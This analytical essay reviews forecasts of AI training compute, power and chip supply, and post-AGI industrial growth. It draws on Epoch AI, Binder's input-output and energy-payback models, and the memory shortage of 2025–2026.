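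This is a forecast of demand. EPRI did not model whether anyone could supply that much power, and was unsure whether 10-gigawatt training runs would be feasible by 2030. Developers might also respond to the limit on run length by accepting slower growth in compute.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does address supply. It says that American efforts to build power infrastructure are probably enough for training runs of around 10 gigawatts. It projects that chip production will allow training runs 100,000 times larger than GPT-4's by 2030. The main uncertainty it identifies is whether investment will continue.

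The agreement between these sources is weaker evidence than it looks. The previous edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) has nearly the same passage on chips, and both editions rely on Epoch AI's 2024 study. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) calculates that the largest AI supercomputer of 2030 would need 2 million chips, between 1% and 27% of that year's output, but takes its growth rates from the same study. An error in Epoch AI's assumptions about packaging or memory would affect all of them.

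The 2026 report also gives two figures for growth in training compute by 2030. Its summary says 125-fold growth is possible without hitting hard limits, while its main text says that continuing the trend would mean about 3,000-fold growth. The largest known runs of 2025 used about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so 125-fold growth would bring them to 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and 3,000-fold growth to 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, six times what Epoch AI thought feasible.

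### Does training compute still matter as much?

All these estimates concern the size of a single training run. But much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning and from inference, the computation a model uses when it answers. If developers can improve models by using more computation per answer, progress may continue even if training runs can't get any larger.

Epoch AI replies that developers will want to expand both training and inference. Evidence so far suggests that using ten times as much computing for training can cut the computing needed for inference to about a tenth. A company that spends 1 unit of computing on training and 100 on inference could then get the same results from 10 units of each, cutting the total from 101 to 20. So long as this trade-off lasts, cheaper or more useful inference is no reason to stop expanding training.

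Nesov doubted in 2025 that reinforcement learning would create many new abilities. He cited a study in which models trained this way did better than the original models when both had only a few attempts at each problem. With enough attempts, between 8 and 400 depending on the test, the original models solved more. This suggested that the training mostly made models more reliable at things they could already do. The mathematical results of 2026 make that hard to believe for problems with checkable answers, though it could still be true for other problems.

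Reinforcement learning also changes which inputs are scarce. It needs little human-written text. DeepSeek turned tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and answers into trillions of tokens of training data for its R1 model. Separate data centres can generate attempts at problems without constantly exchanging results, so the power available at one site matters less, though the total supply of chips is as important as before.

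### When growth should slow

Showing that something is feasible doesn't show that anyone will pay for it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, makes this point about Epoch AI's study, which had left investment decisions outside its scope. Epoch AI later argued that investors would wait to see what one generation of products earned before paying for the next. Larger projects also take longer to build. Training compute that grows fourfold a year rises tenfold every 20 months. If each tenfold step took three years instead, growth would slow to about 2.2-fold a year.

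Growth must also slow once a single run uses most of the chips one company can get. In 2025, the largest runs used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. Training compute was growing about 4.5-fold a year and installed computing power 2.3-fold, so this share was nearly doubling every year. At those rates, it would pass a quarter, roughly the largest share Epoch AI had thought one run could get, in early 2029. If runs also became 15% longer each year, they would need fewer chips at once, and the date would move to early 2030.

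Nesov reaches a similar date from cost. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, planned for 2026, would have about 160 times the computing power of the system that trained GPT-4 in 2022, an increase of 3.55-fold a year. The largest training systems cost $4–5 billion in 2024, and Abilene would cost $22–28 billion, an increase of 2.35-fold a year. At that rate, the largest system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considered the 2028 figure just about plausible and the 2030 figure out of reach unless AI had become a transformative commercial success.

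Once budgets stop growing, computing power can grow only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. From 2022 to 2028, the largest training systems would have grown about 2,000-fold (3.55-fold a year for six years). At 1.4-fold a year, another 2,000-fold increase would take about 23 years (ln 2,000 / ln 1.4 ≈ 22.6), until around 2050.

Nesov's forecast is compatible with Epoch AI's until 2030. He expects the $140 billion system of 2028 to train models with about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Two years of growth at 1.4-fold a year would bring that to about 10²⁹, the same figure as in *AI in 2030*. The two forecasts differ over how long spending can keep growing fast.

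So far, spending has grown faster than Nesov assumed. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on computing is nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and is growing fourfold a year. That spending covers every use of computing, not just one training system. But at that rate, about $40 billion a year, it would be enough to pay for a $140 billion system in about four years, so Nesov's 2028 figure now looks plausible. The $770 billion system still depends on revenue that no company has yet earned.

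A commenter on Nesov's post tested the slowdown from the supply side. The commenter modeled the computing power available for a training run as growing because chips improve (1.35-fold a year), factories make more AI chips (1.65-fold) and the largest run uses a bigger share of them (1.5-fold). Together, these multiply to about 3.3-fold a year, close to Nesov's figure. AI chips were using only 5% to 10% of TSMC's most advanced capacity, so production could grow quickly by taking over lines that made other chips. After that, further growth would require new fabs. The commenter expected production to then grow 1.3-fold a year and chips to improve 1.2-fold, with the share constant, which gives overall growth of about 1.55-fold a year.

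Nesov reached nearly the same rate by assuming that investment grows 10% a year, and moved the date for the second 2,000-fold increase to about 2045. Other commenters said the slowdown could be sharper, because chip designers might spend less on research if their sales stopped growing, and chips would then improve more slowly. They also said a slowdown in computing power by 2029 might not be obvious in AI progress until 2031 or 2032, because developers take time to make full use of larger systems.

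Nesov can't rule out the long slowdown but doesn't particularly expect it. If AI earns enough to justify a $770 billion system, spending can keep growing, but each further increase in chip production will depend on fabs that companies started building four or five years earlier. Even EPRI, which used the existing trend as its best guess, wrote that the uncertainty was "when, not if" growth would slow. If the largest run used 10 gigawatts in 2030 and that figure kept doubling every year, the largest run in 2037 would need all the generating capacity in the United States.

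## The case that physical reasoning predicts very fast growth

The supply forecasts for 2030 assume that people will build power plants and chip factories at roughly today's speeds. AGI could make that assumption wrong, because machines that can do people's work could also build more machines. Forecasters who start with physical inputs and allow for this predict some of the fastest growth rates in the debate.

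Ajeya Cotra has argued that a vast population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) within a year or two. JS Denain and Anson Ho of Epoch AI split such claims into two parts. The first is that AI will improve very quickly once it automates AI research, which they find quite plausible. The second is that enough brilliant AI workers could then build these technologies within a couple of years. Many people have studied the first part, but Denain and Ho think hardly anyone has worked out how hard a particular technology is to build.

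As a remedy, they propose the procedure described earlier, in which a forecaster estimates how long a specified AI workforce would take to build one technology. They expect three objections.

One is that futurists already do this. Economists estimate how much AGI would raise GDP, but Denain and Ho point out that a hundredfold rise wouldn't tell anyone whether people could upload their brains or reach other stars. Engineering studies come closer. Armstrong and Sandberg took a 1980s design for a self-copying space probe, added a method for taking planets apart, and argued that humanity could launch a project to colonise the reachable universe within decades. But such studies don't include an explicit AI workforce with a stated size and speed.

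Another objection is that the future is too uncertain. Denain and Ho respond by citing engineering forecasts that came true, though they admit that they chose examples that had succeeded.

The last objection is that nobody can model a mind far smarter than their own. The reply is that forecasters don't need to. If a billion AIs, each as good as a top human expert, could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, then a billion smarter ones could too. This reasoning works well for showing what smarter AIs could do, but it is less informative about what they couldn't do, since they might find a method that the experts would miss.

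Denain and Ho know of only one public study that follows their procedure, Damon Binder's work on energy. It is part of a larger attempt to calculate how fast an automated economy could grow.

### How fast an economy can copy itself

Binder, a physicist by training, works at Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, where Cotra wrote her forecast. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he assumes that AGI exists but that no other new technology appears. He starts from the fact that companies can manufacture machines but not workers, so a second factory is of little use if nobody is free to staff it. An economy that could build its own workers would escape this limit and could grow as fast as its factories and power plants could reproduce themselves.

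He estimates that speed using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s, and the US government still compiles them from surveys of businesses. The entries for aluminium, for example, include the electricity, ore and machining used to make it. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry owns. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest such an economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made.

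An invented economy with two industries shows how this works. It has one kind of machine, which companies install permanently in either a steel mill or a workshop:

- In a mill, a machine makes 20 tonnes of steel a year.
- In a workshop, a machine builds one new machine a year, using 10 tonnes of steel.
- A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

One machine in a workshop can build one new machine a year, using half the output of another machine in a mill. An economy with 100 machines in workshops and 50 in mills can therefore build 100 new ones a year. Of these, 15 replace machines that wear out, so the economy gains 85. It grows at a rate of 85/150, or 0.57 a year, and doubles in about 15 months.

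No other mix grows faster. For example, with 50 machines in workshops and 100 in mills, the workshops could build only 50 new machines a year, and three-quarters of the mills would stand idle. Growth would start at 0.23 a year.

For hundreds of industries, the same balance is

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists the output of each industry. Ax is the materials that production uses up, Dx is the equipment that replaces what wears out, and gKx is the extra equipment the economy needs to grow at rate g. Von Neumann's maximum is the g at which every industry grows at the same rate and no output is left over.

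### The result for American industry

Binder applied this method to the 2017 US tables, which cover 402 industries, and found that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. His series of technical posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), breaks the result down. The figures below are for plants that run around the clock, as in a wartime mobilisation, stopping only for normal maintenance. Each row adds an assumption to the rows above it.

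| Assumption | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computing replace labour, at a cost | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Mining and fuel extraction need twice as much equipment | 0.70 | 12 months |
| New equipment takes a month to start producing, and buildings six months | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

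Consumption makes the biggest difference to growth, and Binder expects competition to hold it down. Suppose two countries of equal size could each grow at 0.8 a year by reinvesting all their output. If one did so and the other reinvested only half, the first would produce about twice as much as the second after two years.

Binder assumes that a mass-produced robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four people, because it can work around the clock. At $30 an hour, its work would cover that cost in six weeks. He plays down the risk that robots and computing will cost more, claiming that even a tenfold increase would not change growth significantly. But in his own tables, that increase cuts the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46. This is a significant drop, although output would still double every 18 months, which is extremely fast.

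Raw materials slow growth less than one might expect. Mining is only about 1% of output, so the economy could cope with much poorer ores. Copper is the most worrying of the common metals, but aluminium can replace it in most electrical uses. Oil is a harder constraint, because building the equipment for an economy four times the present size would use up most of it, and burning coal on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

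Binder therefore also calculated growth for an economy that runs on solar panels with four hours of battery storage. At 2023 costs, it would grow at 0.37 a year, doubling in a little under two years. At the costs projected for 2030, the rate would be 0.45. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that four hours of storage is not nearly enough for reliable power, and Binder agreed. With no storage at all, the rate at 2023 costs would be 0.61, so the growth rate depends a lot on how many factories could stop at night.

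### Why the first doubling takes several years

These rates apply to an economy already arranged for growth. Like the invented economy with too many mills, the American economy has a different mix. Machinery makes up about 1% of its output, compared with 17% in the fastest-growing mix, and construction makes up about 5%, compared with nearly 20%. Much of the rest goes into homes, shops and health care, which are valuable but can't be used to build factories.

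In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates the fastest route from the present mix to the ideal one without letting anyone's consumption fall. Machinery output doubles within months because it starts so small. Electricity and other utilities grow the slowest of the essential industries because they are already large and expanding them takes a lot of equipment. Everything needs energy, so Binder treats energy output as the best single measure of the economy's size.

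If plants keep running their current hours, energy output doubles after 4.3 years and again 1.9 years later. Running plants around the clock shortens the first doubling to 2.4 years, but construction delays and realistic levels of saving lengthen it again to four or five years. The number of robots passes 20 million around year four.

The size of the initial investment matters much less than the growth rate. In a simpler version of the model, investors put 13% of GDP into a separate automated sector, and total output doubles in about five years. If they put in only 0.1%, doubling takes about twelve years.

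On these figures, if AGI arrived in 2030, it would not double the energy supply until about 2034. Today's shortages of power and factories would therefore still matter during the first years of a takeoff, even if Binder is right about everything after that.

### What delays do to growth

Long lead times are the usual reason for expecting physical growth to be slow. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* includes a simple model of their effect. If an economy would grow at rate a without delays, and new equipment starts producing only after T years, the actual growth rate g satisfies

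g = a × e^(−gT)

With a = 0.8 and a delay of six months, g is 0.6. With a delay of four and a half years, about as long as a new chip fab takes today, g is 0.25. So even if every machine and building in the economy took as long to build as a fab, output would double every 2.7 years.

Delays slow growth more when growth is faster. An economy that could otherwise double every 25 days would take about three months to double if its equipment took six months to start producing.

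Binder also leaves out time spent waiting in a queue. A customer may wait years for a turbine because the manufacturer has other orders, but building the turbine takes much less time, and more factories would shorten the queue. Leaving out the wait is reasonable for an economy that has already built those factories, but it would be too optimistic for the first few years.

The same part of the series drops the assumption that companies keep using the methods of 2017. Companies chose those methods, which rely on durable, labour-saving machines, when labour was expensive and borrowing was cheap. Automated companies would have reasons to use more labour and less durable machines. A machine built to last 30 years is a poor investment in an economy that doubles every year and grows a billionfold in that time. A steel mill of 1947, with more workers and less machinery, might be a better model than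 a modern one. Automated companies could also do without offices. With changes like these, Binder's central estimate of the doubling time falls to between four and eight months, though he assumes that AGI eliminates all regulatory delays.

### Energy payback time

To find out how much further better technology could go, Binder calculates energy payback time, which is how long an energy system must run to produce the energy it took to build. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, its payback time is ten days. Even if all of its output went into making more panels, and everything else were free, the stock of panels could grow by at most a tenth per day. In general,

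g ≤ 1/T

where T is the payback time. For the ten-day panel, the shortest possible doubling time is 10 × ln 2, or about a week. An economy that depends on these panels can't keep growing faster than they do. It may well grow more slowly, because a short payback time doesn't guarantee that anything else can keep up.

Other industries have payback times too. A steel mill's is the time it takes to make enough steel to replace its own equipment, including the steel its suppliers use. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* compares these times in an automated economy that runs on present-day solar farms. Electricity has the longest, at 1.6 years. Machine tools are next at 29 days, and steel takes 19 days. Electricity alone therefore keeps the economy's growth rate below 0.64 a year, and the calculated maximum for the whole economy is 0.48.

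Solar farms take this long partly because manufacturers build them to last 25 years. Binder, with help from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, designed a system to last one year. The panel is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, which robots would unroll over the ground and staple down. It contains two very thin layers of perovskite, a material that absorbs light. Iron-air batteries supply power at night. They turn iron ore into metal as they charge, and the metal rusts as they discharge. An aluminium line carries the electricity 1,000 kilometres.

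Making all this takes about 900,000 joules for each watt the system delivers. A watt is one joule per second, so the system delivers that much energy in 900,000 seconds, or 10.4 days. The panels account for about a sixth of the energy used in manufacturing. Nearly two-thirds goes into the cables, converters and transmission lines, so a system beside the factories would take 4.3 days.

A payback time of 10.4 days would allow the system to double in about a week. Delays lengthen this a little, because factories use energy to process materials days before the finished panels produce any. The factories themselves matter more, since they also take energy to build. In a slow-growing economy, each factory spreads that cost over decades of output. In one growing at rate g, the average factory is only 1/g old, so each panel has to carry a larger share. Including this cost, Binder's figures give

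g × (10.4 + 154g) = 1

with g measured per day. The solution is g = 0.054, a doubling time of 13 days. Adding the delays in processing materials and building factories raises it to 16 days. Even if every link in the supply chain added another twelve days, the shortest doubling time for each of Binder's designs would still be no more than about a month.

Growth this fast could not last long. Solar panels covering all the world's land would supply about 6,000 terawatts, compared with the 18 terawatts the world uses today. If the system started at 18 terawatts and doubled every 16 days, it would cover all the land in four and a half months, unless waste heat stopped it sooner.

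The design also needs technology that does not yet exist at scale. Nobody mass-produces panels with two perovskite layers. Researchers have shown the battery's catalyst lasting hundreds of hours, but it would have to last a year. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out at around 100 terawatts, although seawater could supply more iodine and other panel designs might avoid caesium. Still, Binder's conclusion leaves a lot of room for error. Even if the payback time were ten times as long, the energy system could double in about ten weeks.

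### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

Before Binder's series, Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The industrial explosion*, had described how such growth might begin. They divide it into three stages.

In the first, human workers wear cameras and microphones, and AI tells them how to do each task better. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could double the output of individual workers and triple that of whole firms, and that people who lose office jobs could double the number of manual workers. Together, these gains would raise physical output about tenfold within a few years, without any robots.

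That seems too fast. Well-directed workers can get more out of existing factories, but producing ten times as much steel or cement would take far more electricity. In Binder's model, even with robots, energy output takes about five to eight years to grow eightfold.

In the second stage, robots replace human workers, and robot factories build more robot factories. American manufacturers own about twice as much physical capital, by value, as they produce in a year, which suggests that this capital could double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar shorten this to a year or less, mainly because AI would manage factories better and run them at night. Binder's much more detailed calculation gives about the same figure, but the two estimates aren't fully independent, because Binder helped suggest the method to Davidson and Hadshar, and Davidson commented on Binder's series.

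The third stage is nanotechnology, which they think could eventually double in days or weeks. Part of their evidence is that fruit fly populations can double in days, and rats in about six weeks. Denain and Ho accept that this proves physical things can multiply quickly, but consider it weak evidence about machines. Binder's energy calculation is a better check. Nanotechnology that stored power overnight and sent it across a country would have the same energy requirements as his solar design, so it would take weeks to double. If it did everything locally, energy requirements alone could not rule out doubling in several days.

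Davidson and Hadshar also expect growth to accelerate, because robots get cheaper as companies make more of them. They estimate that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, and the number of robots at first doubled once a year, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months, and the three after that nine months. The number of robots would rise 512-fold in just over five years. If this pattern continued indefinitely, the number would become infinite within six years, so some limit would have to stop it.

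### Possible or likely?

On the Effective Altruism Forum, Vasco Grilo reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, and briefly criticized Binder's work. He thought the analyses showed that an industrial explosion was possible but showed "very little about its likelihood".

This is right, and Binder partly agrees. He argues that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation will not happen. He writes that they may be correct, but that this is a claim about technology rather than economics. His calculations start after the technology works, so they give no date for AGI, and he considers current systems "not close" to it.

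He does argue that robots would follow quickly. Some remote jobs already require spatial reasoning and real-time control, so an AI that could do every remote job could also operate machinery. People have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the 1940s, and more recently to perform surgery, which shows that machines can do skilled work under competent control. This is good evidence about the machines, but weaker evidence that AI will learn to control them as soon as it masters office work, because far more data exists on writing and programming than on handling objects.

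The calculations also assume that AGI needs about as much computing power as Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. In Binder's model, a $425,000 server and its share of a data centre could then do the work of more than a hundred people. At Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's lower estimate of 10²⁰, one AI worker would need about 3,300 such servers, costing $1.4 billion, and robots could not pay for themselves. Binder accepts that growth could be much slower if computing were a thousand times more expensive, but expects its cost to fall quickly.

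Chip production may limit growth even if AGI needs few chips per worker. Another LessWrong user replied to Binder that cutting-edge chip production could be the main bottleneck, if not for the first doubling then perhaps by the fourth. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that companies could make up for long lead times by expanding production more. He conceded that he had not investigated this in detail, and that his tables might obscure the problem by including chips in a larger industry.

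Input-output tables show how much it costs to expand an industry, but not whether more money can speed up the expansion. In Binder's tables, computing has one of the shortest payback times, ten days, even though new fabs are among the slowest things people build. His energy study has the same problem. He thinks robots, vehicles and chips could well limit growth more than energy does, because their supply chains are longer, and he finds them harder to analyse from first principles.

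### Tasks that only people can do

Economists more often object that some tasks will resist automation. Jones and Tonetti call these tasks "weak links" and estimate that the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily more of one can make up for less of another, is well below one. If so, the remaining human tasks would hold back output even if machines became extremely good at most tasks. In their model, which is fitted to the history of automation, growth accelerates very slowly. Output is only 4% higher by 2040, and 19% higher by 2060, than it would be without the acceleration.

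Binder replies that people whose jobs disappear can move to the tasks that remain. If one task in twenty still needs people, production can grow 20-fold before it runs out of workers, and by then AI could probably do those tasks too. This assumes that displaced office workers can learn the remaining jobs, but it shows that a few tasks AI can't do would not prevent production from growing enormously.

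The argument is much weaker if automation comes gradually. By the same arithmetic, output can at most double while half of all tasks still need people, and at most quadruple while a quarter do. If moving from a half to a quarter took 20 years, it would add about 3.5 percentage points to annual growth. Binder assumes nearly everything is automated at once, while Jones and Tonetti model how the economy might get there, so much of their disagreement is about the speed of automation. They also measure different things. Binder counts physical production, so his economy can double its factories while child care remains as slow and expensive as before.

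### Whether anyone would allow it

Another reader of Binder's series asked who would want to buy a car every other day. Production normally grows to meet demand, and people may not want twice as much every year. One answer was that governments could put the output into an arms race, which has no obvious upper limit. Ordinary demand would also absorb the growth for a while. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or between three and four doublings.

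Governments could also forbid the expansion. Forethought, the research group that produced the interview, says Binder's result of roughly annual doubling holds even under heavy regulation. That is plausible for rules that add costs and delays, since even multi-year delays leave growth fast by historical standards. But the economy could not get around a limit on the number of robots or power plants by building faster.

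Binder thinks such limits would not last, because people in a place that refused robots would see its neighbours get rich. But in his model, governments would also have a reason to act early. During the first years of the boom, investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, raising the prices of physical goods. Voters would face these higher prices before they got most of the benefits, while the robot industry was still small enough to restrict. Governments would have to weigh this against the military risk of delay, since a rival that started two years earlier would have four times the production if output doubled every year.

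## Whether chips, memory and power are limiting AI now

Binder's calculations begin after AGI arrives. Until then, developers depend on factories and power grids that people have to build, and by 2026 both were in short supply. Memory was the scarcest input to AI chips, and data centres in some regions had to wait years for a grid connection. These shortages were slowing AI's growth, but the computing power of newly sold chips was still more than doubling every year.

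### How fast chip sales are growing

Chip companies don't publish how much computing power they sell, so Epoch AI estimates it from their revenue. It divides the revenue by estimated prices to get the number of chips of each type. It then converts each chip to a number of H100s, based on its peak speed with 8-bit numbers. Google's TPUv7, for instance, counts as about 2.3 H100s.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, an unusual year because ChatGPT and GPT-4 had set off a rush to buy Nvidia's new H100 and sales started from a small base. Nvidia's revenue from computing products rose from $11.3 billion to $38.9 billion in the financial year that covers most of 2023, and to $102.3 billion in the next. Revenue grew 2.6-fold in the second year, down from 3.4-fold in the first, but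 the increase in dollars was more than twice as large.

Growth could have slowed because customers wanted fewer extra chips or because suppliers could not make them. Supply was the main limit in 2025 and 2026. The makers of HBM sold out and memory prices soared, whereas weaker demand should have made the parts that go into AI chips cheaper and easier to get.

The faint signs of a further slowdown since 2024 may reflect only the timing of Nvidia's Rubin chips, which had no recorded sales by the end of July.

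Chip sales figures are a poor guide to power shortages because Epoch AI counts a chip when it is sold, even if it then sits in a warehouse until a data centre has the electricity to run it.

### Why memory became the scarcest part

To see which parts were scarce, Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's supply of each went to the four largest designers of AI chips: Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. It also estimated how these companies divided their spending among the parts.

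| Component | Share of world supply used by the four designers, 2025 | Share of their component spending, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | over 90% | 63% |
| Advanced packaging | over 90% | 15% |
| Advanced processor wafers | about 12% | 13–14% |

These figures are partly guesswork. TSMC doesn't disclose its packaging capacity, for example, and the HBM figure is based on Micron's estimate that the market was worth $35 billion in 2025. But the errors would have to be enormous to close the gap between 12% and 90%.

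AI chip designers that are short of processor wafers can outbid phone and PC makers, which use most of them. They have almost no other buyers to outbid for HBM and packaging, so only new capacity can ease those shortages.

Packaging was a tighter constraint than HBM until early 2025. TSMC then expanded packaging so quickly that the four designers' share of it fell to 80–85%. Their use of HBM rose to nearly the whole supply in the second half of the year. According to Epoch AI, part of that rise came from American export controls, which closed the Chinese market to HBM. The rest came from a surge in production of chips with more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200.

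The B300 also does a little over twice as much 8-bit arithmetic as the H200, so the computing power per gigabyte of memory has hardly changed. Unless that ratio rises, the computing power sold each year can't grow much faster than the supply of HBM.

The shortage has spread well beyond AI. HBM consists of stacked DRAM, the working memory of phones and computers. As manufacturers moved production to HBM, ordinary DRAM ran short too. In April, IndustryWeek's *Another Chip Shortage Is on the Horizon* (2026) reported price rises of up to 60% on some Samsung chips. The market research firm IDC has since estimated that DRAM prices have risen two- to threefold.

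Forecasts of when the memory shortage will end differ. SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, expects 2027 to be the worst year (Roach 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*), and in October the company warned that the shortage could last through 2030 (Ganglani 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Samsung also expects the shortage to worsen in 2027, and to last through 2028 (Chen 2026, *Samsung*, a report on the company's earnings call).

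Others expect the shortage to ease much sooner. Sigmaintell, a Beijing consultancy, expects the gap between supply and demand to narrow significantly in 2027 and thinks the market may fall in 2029 (Chiang, 2026, *Sigmaintell*). Some investors fear that chipmakers will overbuild, which could produce a glut by 2028 (Wang, 2026, *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*).

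Memory companies have an interest in predicting a long shortage, since worried customers sign long contracts, but customers have now signed them. SK Hynix has agreements covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, and Samsung is moving 60–70% of its capacity into binding multi-year deals. SK Hynix's M15X factory should produce meaningful volumes in 2027, and Micron's new factory in Boise, Idaho, should add to supply that year, according to the Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Why DRAM prices keep rising in the age of AI*. But a few new factories won't be enough if AI chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year. A shortage through 2027 looks likely, and after that it depends mostly on whether AI companies keep increasing their orders.

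### Electricity and the grid

Many people expected power to be the tightest limit. In an opinion piece for Arab News, the investor Jeffrey Wu called electricity the most immediate constraint on AI, writing that "silicon can be manufactured quickly; high-voltage transmission cannot." Utilities in Arizona, Georgia and Ohio had warned that new substations might take almost a decade.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes the most widely used figures on electricity use. It estimates that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts, and it expected them to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030 (Patel and Singh, 2026, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*).

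Data centres' electricity use rose 17% in 2025, while global electricity use rose 3%, according to the IET, a British engineering institution. In AI-focused data centres it rose 50%, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Major AI providers reported that their users tripled and their revenue grew fivefold in about a year. Five technology companies now invest more than the whole world does in oil and gas production.

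Despite this boom, the IEA left its outlook for 2030 close to the one it had published in 2025. In *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), it explains that bottlenecks in energy and technology supply limit how much companies can build in the near term. Its chart of delays, which runs to six years, includes gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory and packaging. The agency therefore judges that supply affects how much electricity data centres will use in 2030 more than demand does.

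Projects totalling more than 2,500 gigawatts are waiting for grid connections worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. That total includes solar farms and batteries as well as data centres, so it doesn't measure AI's unmet demand. The IEA thinks better grid equipment and more flexible connection rules could allow up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects to connect in the near term. If so, much of the delay comes from how people run the grid, and governments could shorten it without waiting for new power lines.

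In *Thoughts on the AI buildout* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel and Romeo Dean, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, describe a way to get more power from the existing grid. Most power lines run well below capacity except at peak demand. A Duke University study found that if data centres agreed to cut their use for 0.25% of the time, or about 22 hours a year, the American grid could supply another 76 gigawatts.

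Data centres can also generate their own power. Orders for gas turbines to supply them rose 70% in 2025, and the IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power by 2030, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*.

Single data centres have grown quickly, although one reader of Patel and Dean's essay objected that no one-gigawatt site existed and that a company could not simply connect one to the grid anywhere in the United States. According to Epoch AI, the largest site had the computing power of about 80,000 H100s in August 2024 and about 300,000 in June 2025. Epoch found in June 2026 that the computing power of the largest site had been doubling every seven months. The sites' power use has grown more slowly than their computing power because newer chips do more computing per watt.

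At the end of 2026, memory looks like the binding constraint on the global supply of AI chips, while power limits where and how soon companies can install them. Wu's comparison between silicon and transmission lines proved misleading, because a data centre can install its own gas turbines but can't make its own HBM. The judgement for 2026 is less certain than the one for 2025, since Epoch AI's component estimates stop at the end of 2025 and the later evidence is mostly prices, contracts and company statements. The binding constraint could also shift again, because Rubin uses TSMC's newer 3-nanometre process and Epoch AI expects advanced processor wafers to become a more serious bottleneck in the next few years.

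### Scarcity, prices and new supply

Economists' standard reply to warnings about shortages is that scarcity raises prices, high prices make it profitable to expand, and supply grows. Patel and Dean apply this argument to AI, warning readers not to "underrate the elasticity of supply", meaning how much more suppliers produce when prices rise.

Patel and Dean's main example is chip factories. TSMC had invested about $150 billion over five years. Nvidia used roughly a fifth of TSMC's capacity and was making about $100 billion a year in profit, so one year's profit could pay for the last three years of TSMC's investment. They call this a "fab capex overhang", meaning that AI companies could afford far more factories than anyone was building.

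They make the same argument about power. The largest gas turbine makers expected to sell about 100 gigawatts of turbines for $100 billion over five years, and were investing about $5 billion a year across all their divisions. If AI companies paid twice the price, the extra $100 billion would equal 20 years of that investment.

AI companies would have good reason to pay more for power. Power generation is only about 7% of a data centre's cost, while chips are 60–70% and, by Patel and Dean's estimate, lose all their value within three years. Each month that finished chips sit idle for lack of electricity therefore wastes nearly 2% of the data centre's cost. Paying double for power generation would be worthwhile if it got the chips running about four months sooner.

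Some evidence supports this reply. TSMC's packaging capacity more than quadrupled in two years, so packaging stopped being the tightest limit. Samsung and SK Hynix plan to spend more than $500 billion on new factories in South Korea, according to CSIS's *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*. In *Ways to think about token pricing*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans called the present situation "transitory" because at least a trillion dollars of data-centre investment was coming.

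But memory makers have responded cautiously to very high prices. In the third quarter of 2026, SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62 billion) on revenue of 104.6 trillion, a margin of 80%. It planned to spend at least 40 trillion won on capacity in the whole year, up from about 30 trillion in 2025. That minimum was about half of the third quarter's profit.

Part of the reason is that suppliers have to bet on demand lasting. Patel and Dean point out that at normal margins, a factory for turbines or transformers pays off only if demand lasts 10 to 30 years. In the early 2000s, turbine makers expanded to meet a boom in electricity demand that never came, and the excess capacity nearly bankrupted them. SK Hynix's shares fell by just over half from their mid-year peak, as investors worried that AI spending would slow. IDC (2026) says that the major memory producers are putting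 profitability ahead of volume. Long contracts reduce the risk, and buyers could reduce it further by paying for factories themselves, as some have reportedly offered to do.

Even suppliers willing to expand need time to add output. At the lead times for leading-edge chips, a decision made at the end of 2026 would add output around the end of 2028 if the company put new machines in an existing factory, and around 2031 if it had to build a new one. Higher prices can lead companies to start these projects sooner, but they do much less to shorten them. The argument that higher prices will increase supply is therefore fairly weak for 2027, though it is strong for the 2030s.

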